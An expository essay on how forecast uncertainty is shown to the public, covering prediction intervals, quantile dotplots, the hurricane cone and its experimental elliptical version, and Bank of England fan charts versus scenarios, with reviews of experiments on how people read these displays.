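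Experiments on everyday forecasts suggest that people can use intervals well when making decisions. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) gave people forecasts of daytime high and night-time low temperatures, either as single values or with 80% intervals. People given the intervals had more precise expectations of the temperature and made better decisions.

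Drawing the interval led some people to mistake its two ends for the night-time low and the daytime high. They read a range of possible values for one temperature as a forecast of two. The mistake is easy to make because weather reports usually show a high and a low. People were less likely to make it when the interval was given only in words.

An interval also fixes one level of risk for everybody. Someone going to a job interview may accept only a 2% chance of missing the bus, while someone going shopping may accept 30%. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested displays that let each passenger choose their own level of risk. Participants decided when to catch a bus, with money at stake, after seeing a single arrival time, a verbal statement of the uncertainty or one of several plots of the distribution.

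One of the drawings was a quantile dotplot, which divides a distribution into equally likely outcomes and draws a dot for each. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance. A passenger who accepts a 10% risk can count two dots from the early end and arrive before the third. The shop that earns 4 dollars on each sale and loses 1 dollar on each leftover unit could use the same display. It should order enough that four of the 20 dots lie above its order, which on the bell curve means about 58 units.

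When a display showed a bus's possible arrival times as 50 dots, people's decisions earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than with a single arrival time. Their decisions were also more consistent. Cumulative curves, which show the probability that the bus will have come by each minute, did nearly as well. Both displays led to better decisions than verbal statements, whose usefulness depended on which probability they gave. This supports reporting a distribution when readers have different aims. However, the participants made many similar decisions and had time to learn the display, and a passenger glancing at a phone may not have that time.

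### The hurricane cone

The cone on US hurricane maps is a prediction set that millions of people see. The National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* explains how forecasters have drawn it since 2007. They predict where the storm's centre will be at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. They draw a circle around each predicted position, with a radius equal to the 67th percentile of their position errors at that lead time over the previous five years. The cone is the area these circles sweep out.

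Apart from the small-sample correction, the method for sizing a storm cone is split conformal prediction, with the distance error as the score and a separate cut-off for each lead time. At each lead time, the cone's circles are the same size for every storm, so they cover predictable storms more often than erratic ones.

*Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) documents how residents misread the forecast map. Many followed the line in the middle and ignored the cone. When Hurricane Charley approached in August 2004, the line pointed to the Tampa area, but the storm came ashore further south, near Punta Gorda. The landfall surprised many people there, although it was inside the cone. The cone shows only where the storm's centre may go, but other residents thought it showed the whole area in danger.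 Wind, rain and flooding can reach places well outside it. The cone is drawn from a series of circles, one for each forecast time, and the centre falls outside a given circle about one time in three.

The cone widens with time because forecast errors grow, but some people think the storm itself is growing. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of Ensemble and Summary Displays on Interpretations of Geospatial Uncertainty Data*, found this misreading more often among people who saw a cone, which is a prediction set, than among people who saw possible tracks sampled from the distribution. But people who saw the tracks mistakenly expected more damage at a location that one of the lines happened to cross than at a similar location between the lines.

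In 2026, the Center issued an experimental cone alongside the usual one, and the National Weather Service invited public comments on it until 30 November (*Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics*, 2026). The experimental cone uses ellipses instead of circles. One axis of each ellipse reflects along-track error (how far the storm is ahead of or behind the forecast), and the other reflects cross-track error (how far it is to the left or right). The axes are based on the 90th percentile of each error, and the Center expects the storm's centre to stay within each ellipse 90% of the time.

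Forecasters can raise coverage without making the cone much wider by using ellipses instead of circles. Suppose that at some lead time the along-track and cross-track errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 60 and 40 miles. A circle with 67% coverage has a radius of about 75 miles. An ellipse with 90% coverage reaches 129 miles ahead and behind but only 86 miles to each side, so the cone would be about 15% wider. If the two kinds of error were equally large, going from 67% to 90% would widen it by 44%.

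These figures assume that the ellipse as a whole has 90% coverage. Setting each axis separately at its own 90th percentile does not achieve this. Each axis would then be 1.645 standard deviations long on either side of the forecast, and for independent normal errors the ellipse would contain the storm's centre with probability

1 − exp(−1.645² / 2) = 74%.

Both errors fall within their own 90% limits 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and the ellipse covers less than that because it leaves out the corners, where both errors are fairly large. To cover 90%, the ellipse must extend 2.146 standard deviations from its center along each axis, which is 30% farther.

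The two announcements give no scaling factor, so it is unclear whether the Center lengthens the axes in this way. Assuming independent normal errors, the claim of 90% would be right if it does and about 16 points too high if it doesn't. Forecasters can avoid that assumption by using past forecasts. For each one, they can divide the along-track and cross-track errors by the lengths of the corresponding axes and take the square root of the sum of the squares. A result above 1 means that the storm was outside the ellipse. If the 90th percentile of these results is 1.3, lengthening both axes by 30% would have given 90% coverage.

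A larger cone would contain the storm's centre more often, but it would not correct the other misreadings. People could still focus on the middle line, and places just outside the cone might seem even safer.

### Coverage at each hour and over the whole track

Even if each ellipse correctly contained 90% of storms, fewer than 90% could stay inside all eight. If a storm's errors at the eight times were independent, it would be inside every 90% ellipse only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and inside every 67% circle only 4% of the time. If a storm inside one region were always inside the others, the figures would be 90% and 67%. Real errors are between these extremes, because a storm that is north of its forecast position after 48 hours is usually still north of it after 60.

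However, staying inside the cone is easier than staying inside every ellipse at the right time. A storm that follows the predicted line but arrives half a day late is outside the ellipse for that hour but still inside the cone. For the usual cone, the two effects roughly cancel, since the Center estimates that the whole track stays inside about 60% to 70% of the time. For the experimental cone, the 90% applies to each ellipse, and finding out how often the whole track stays inside the cone would require counting past tracks.

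The shop has the same problem if it plans a week ahead. Seven separate 90% intervals for daily demand would all contain the actual demand in only 48% of weeks if the days were independent. A simple remedy is to widen each interval until it has a 1/70 chance of missing. The chance that at least one misses is then at most 10%, however the days are related. Each interval would run from about 26 to 74 on the bell curve, instead of 34 to 66.

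A forecaster can usually do better by calibrating on whole paths. Each past storm's score is its largest error over the eight lead times, with each error first divided by the typical error at that lead time. With 99 past storms and a new one exchangeable with them, the 90th smallest score gives a set of eight circles that contains the new storm's entire path with a probability of at least 90%. Each storm must count as one case, because the Center issues many forecasts of it and counting them separately would greatly overstate the amount of evidence.

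### The fan chart and its critics

A fan chart shows prediction intervals for a quantity over time, as bands that spread out from its latest value. The Bank of England was the first central bank to publish such charts, in the 1990s, and others followed. The Bank's current chart gives three nested intervals for inflation at each date. The darkest band should contain inflation in 30 cases out of 100, the darkest band and the next pair together in 60, and the whole fan in 90. As with the hurricane ellipses, the 90% does not apply to the whole path.

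Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasts in 2024 and advised the Bank to drop the fan chart (Bernanke, 2024, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*). MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* quotes the objections that the charts have "weak conceptual foundations" and get little attention from the public. Bernanke preferred scenarios, which show how the economy might develop under different assumptions. According to City AM's *Bank of England commits to 'once in a generation' reform*, the review argued that the public would learn more from scenarios about the reasons for policy choices and the risks to the forecast.

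After a conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for April 2026 presented its forecast only as three scenarios and did not call any of them central. In Scenario A, energy prices fell back as markets expected, and inflation peaked at 3.6%. In Scenario B, energy prices stayed high for longer, and inflation peaked at 3.7%. In Scenario C, energy prices rose sharply and fed through strongly into wages and other prices, so inflation peaked at 6.2%.

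Three scenarios are not a prediction set, because they come with no stated probability that inflation will stay between the lowest and the highest. They also do not show which path is most likely. Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, raised both problems in his June speech *Central reservations*. The speech cites a warning by Charles Goodhart, a former member, that people tend to take the middle of an odd number of scenarios as the central forecast. In April, this would have been wrong, because the path Taylor calculated with the Bank's traditional assumptions lay between A and B.

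Moving from scenario A to C also raised energy prices and the strength of their effect on wages at the same time, so a reader could not tell how much each contributed. Each had three settings, making nine possible combinations, of which the Bank had published three. When Taylor plotted all nine, the size of the energy shock explained most of the differences in the first year, while the effect on wages mattered more in the second and third.

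Taylor mainly argues that uncertainty remains whether or not the Bank shows it: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." Leaving out the chart may make the forecast look more precise than it is and damage the Bank's credibility when the forecast is off by an ordinary amount. Every scenario also departs from some central case, so staff need a central forecast even when they do not publish one.

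The defence has limits, some of which Taylor acknowledges. The fan chart mixed statistics on past errors with ad hoc judgments about future risks, and it had no companion tool for discussing extreme events. The Bank's forecast errors were also persistently on one side from February 2025 to February 2026, which Taylor blames partly on the interest rate path the forecasts assumed. A fan around a biased central forecast can be wide enough on average over decades and still miss repeatedly in one direction.

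### Fan charts and scenarios together

The fan chart returned within three months. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for July 2026 contained a central projection with fan charts and two scenarios, one milder and one adverse. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for November 2026 has the same structure. These are its figures for annual inflation in the last quarter of each year:

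| Year | Weaker demand scenario | Central projection | Adverse inflation scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 2027 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 2028 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 2029 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The fan's width now comes only from past forecast errors, and the committee uses scenarios, rather than a tilt in the fan, to show which way it thinks the risks lean. For the end of 2027, the adverse path is 1.5 percentage points above the central projection, while the weaker path is only 0.4 points below it. The scenarios also include possible causes, such as a longer disruption of energy supplies, which a fan chart cannot show.

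Events in 2026 showed why the probabilities matter. In July's adverse scenario, inflation peaked at 4.5% in the second quarter of 2027. By November, higher energy prices had raised the central projection for that quarter to about 5%. Someone who had read July's scenarios as the limits of what could happen would have been wrong within four months. The July report did warn that inflation could exceed the adverse path, although it called this less likely. The Bank had chosen July's scenarios partly with a new staff method that compares scenarios with a statistical distribution of outcomes to check how well they span the risks. *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which in effect uses a distribution to choose the scenarios.

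The fan's 90% coverage also depends on which past errors staff use to set its width. They use errors since 2004 but leave out the pandemic, which they regard as exceptional. This makes the fan narrower and more useful in ordinary times, but its coverage applies only to times without such a shock. If exceptional periods made up 5% of all quarters and the fan always missed in them, its coverage over all quarters would be 85.5%. Large shocks have also hit since the pandemic. Taylor cites the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), in which staff attribute much of the peak error of 2022 to energy prices and other global factors that forecasters had not foreseen.

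### Which charts people understand

In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested whether the public understands fan charts. They showed inflation forecasts for imaginary economies to 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts, such as financial journalists and central bank staff. Each person saw five charts, each in a different format, and earned a bonus for correct answers.

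The table gives estimates for the public. The last column is the share who correctly stated how likely inflation was to fall within a certain range.

| Format | Ease of understanding, 1 to 7 | Found the most likely value | Stated the right probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 80% | not shown in chart |
| Fan chart (70% and 90%) | 4.4 | 79% | 50% |
| Single range (99%) | 4.0 | 81% | 17% |
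| Forecasters' views as dots | 4.2 | 78% | not shown in chart |
| Box and whiskers (50% and 99%) | 3.9 | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 42% |

People found the point forecast easiest, but half of them thought it showed little uncertainty, when it showed nothing about uncertainty. The dots caused similar confusion. Each dot was a different forecaster's best guess, so dots close together meant that the forecasters agreed, though they might all be wrong. More than three quarters of the public stated a probability for these two formats, though neither gave any basis for one, as nearly all the experts recognised.

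Adding a fan did not make the central forecast harder to find, which resolves one worry about fan charts, at least for people who are paid to look closely. But only half the public could read a probability from the fan, even though the explanation next to it gave the two levels.

McMahon and colleagues conclude that fan charts were the best format overall, but that conclusion depends on counting how much people liked each format. The speedometer, a dial with a probability for each coloured zone, scored slightly higher on their combined measure of accuracy, but people disliked it. The fan chart and the single range also showed different probability levels. The fan marks two levels, whereas someone who knows only the 99% range has to guess the probability of a narrower one. The fan chart's advantage over the single range may therefore come more from showing nested sets instead of one set than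 from using shading instead of lines.

### What happens after a forecast misses

The second experiment by McMahon and colleagues tested whether a fan chart protects a forecaster who turns out to be wrong. It used a representative sample of the UK public. The abstract reports 1,600 participants, but the description of the design reports 1,600 observations and two rounds per person, so there may have been only about 800 people.

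In each round, people first saw 12 years of inflation and the central bank's past forecasts, and predicted inflation for the next three years. They then saw the bank's new forecast, either as single values or with a 70% or 90% fan, and could revise their predictions. Next, they learned the first year's inflation, which differed from the forecast by an amount the researchers had assigned at random. Finally, they saw an updated forecast in the same format.

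| Stage | Within half a percentage point of the best forecast for the last year |
|---|---|
| Before the bank's forecast | 65% |
| After the bank's forecast | 90% |
| After the error | 65% |
| After the updated forecast | 84% |

A single error thus undid the effect of the forecast, and the update did not fully restore it. The effect of the fan chart changed from stage to stage. At first, the expectations of people who saw it were 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than those of people who saw single values. After an "unlucky" error, which moved inflation away from where the bank expected it to end up, they were 0.05 points closer. They were 0.12 points closer after a large unlucky error, and 0.25 points closer if the large error was upwards. Once the bank had updated its forecast, the differences were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

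McMahon and colleagues compare the fan to an insurance policy, with a small loss at first and a larger gain after a bad miss. They argue that it is probably worthwhile even if bad misses are only occasional, but their estimates make this less certain. If distance counts equally at both stages, the initial loss of 0.03 points and the later gain of 0.12 balance only when large unlucky errors follow about one forecast in four, or about one in eight if only the large upward errors count. Across all the errors in the experiment, including the lucky ones, the fan's benefit after the error averaged 0.01 points and was not statistically significant. The case for the fan is stronger if large departures do much more harm than small ones, as a central bank may well believe.

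The experiment also measured trust only indirectly, by how close people's predictions were to the best forecast. People may follow a forecaster they don't trust if they have no better guide. The 70% and 90% fans reduced the effect of errors about equally, which suggests that showing uncertainty mattered more than the exact amount shown.

The fan's width did affect how uncertain people were. At every stage, they gave lower and upper bounds that they thought would "almost certainly" include the outcome. On average, these ranges were only about 0.8 times as wide as the range that had contained the middle half of past inflation. If future inflation varied as much as past inflation and followed a bell curve, such ranges would contain it only about 41% of the time. After seeing the 90% fan, people widened their ranges by about a tenth of that middle-half range, which would raise coverage to about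 45%, so they were still far too certain. The 70% fan had no clear effect at that stage. The payment rule may have discouraged wide ranges, because it paid more for narrower ranges that contained the outcome.

### When expectations change the outcome

*Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* (Rholes and Petersen, 2020; final version 2021) reports an earlier laboratory experiment with less favourable results. Rholes also co-wrote *Anchors aweigh?* Participants forecast inflation one and two periods ahead, over two sequences of 30 periods. Some got no forecast from the central bank, some got its point forecast, and others got the point forecast with a band of one standard deviation on each side, which covers about 68% of outcomes if they follow a bell curve.

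In the main version, seven people shared an economy, and their expectations helped determine inflation. The rule was

inflation = 1.54 × E₁ − 0.58 × E₂ + 0.08 × shock,

where E₁ and E₂ are the group's median forecasts for one and two periods ahead. If the group raised both forecasts by one percentage point, inflation rose by 0.96 points at once. The bank's forecast assumed that people would forecast rationally, so it was a good guide only if most of the group followed it.

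Among people new to the task, 86% made rational one-period forecasts when they saw the bank's point forecast alone, compared with 57% when a band was added and 14% when they saw no forecast. Adding the band also led to larger errors, more disagreement and more uncertainty about inflation two periods ahead, and it lowered the credibility of the bank's point forecast.

To find out why, Rholes and Petersen had other participants forecast alone, each in a separate economy. The bank's forecasts had significantly less credibility in this setting, and neither form consistently reduced disagreement or uncertainty. Rholes and Petersen conclude that a projection works mainly by coordinating people. A group shown a single number has an obvious value to agree on, but when the group sees a band, each member has to wonder whether the others will follow the middle.

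In the study, people stated how far off they thought their inflation forecast might be, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Someone who stated u earned 15/(10 + u) points if inflation fell within u basis points of the forecast, and nothing otherwise. Someone whose errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 basis points would earn the most on average by stating about 28, which would cover the outcome 65% of the time. With a standard deviation of 100, the best answer would be about 65, which would cover the outcome only 48% of the time. The rule therefore rewards people for understating their uncertainty, and more so the more uncertain they are. This affects the stated amounts more than the comparison between the groups, since everyone faced the same rule.

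| | Rholes and Petersen | McMahon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | In a laboratory, in groups of seven or alone | UK public, online and alone |
| Effect of forecasts on inflation | Helped determine it | None |
| Uncertainty shown | One standard deviation (about 68%) | 70% or 90% fan |
| Errors | Arose from shocks and people's forecasts | One per round, assigned at random |
| Main outcome | Rational forecasts, errors and disagreement | Distance from the best forecast before and after an error |

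In both experiments, showing uncertainty weakened the initial effect of a point forecast. It weakened the effect much more in the laboratory, where people had a reason to agree with one another, than in the online experiment, where they did not. Only the online experiment isolated the effect of a single large error by assigning it at random, and the fan chart's advantage appeared there.

The laboratory result applies to inflation more than to storms or buses, since a resident's belief about a hurricane does not change its course. A central bank may gain from publishing a single number because people coordinate on it, even if it makes them too certain. That false certainty is a disadvantage for people who use the forecast to decide about a mortgage or a pay claim. Real households can also stop paying attention after a forecast misses badly, which neither experiment allowed. McMahon and colleagues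 suggest that fan charts might help to prevent this, but their participants earned money for accurate predictions, so they had good reason to keep listening.
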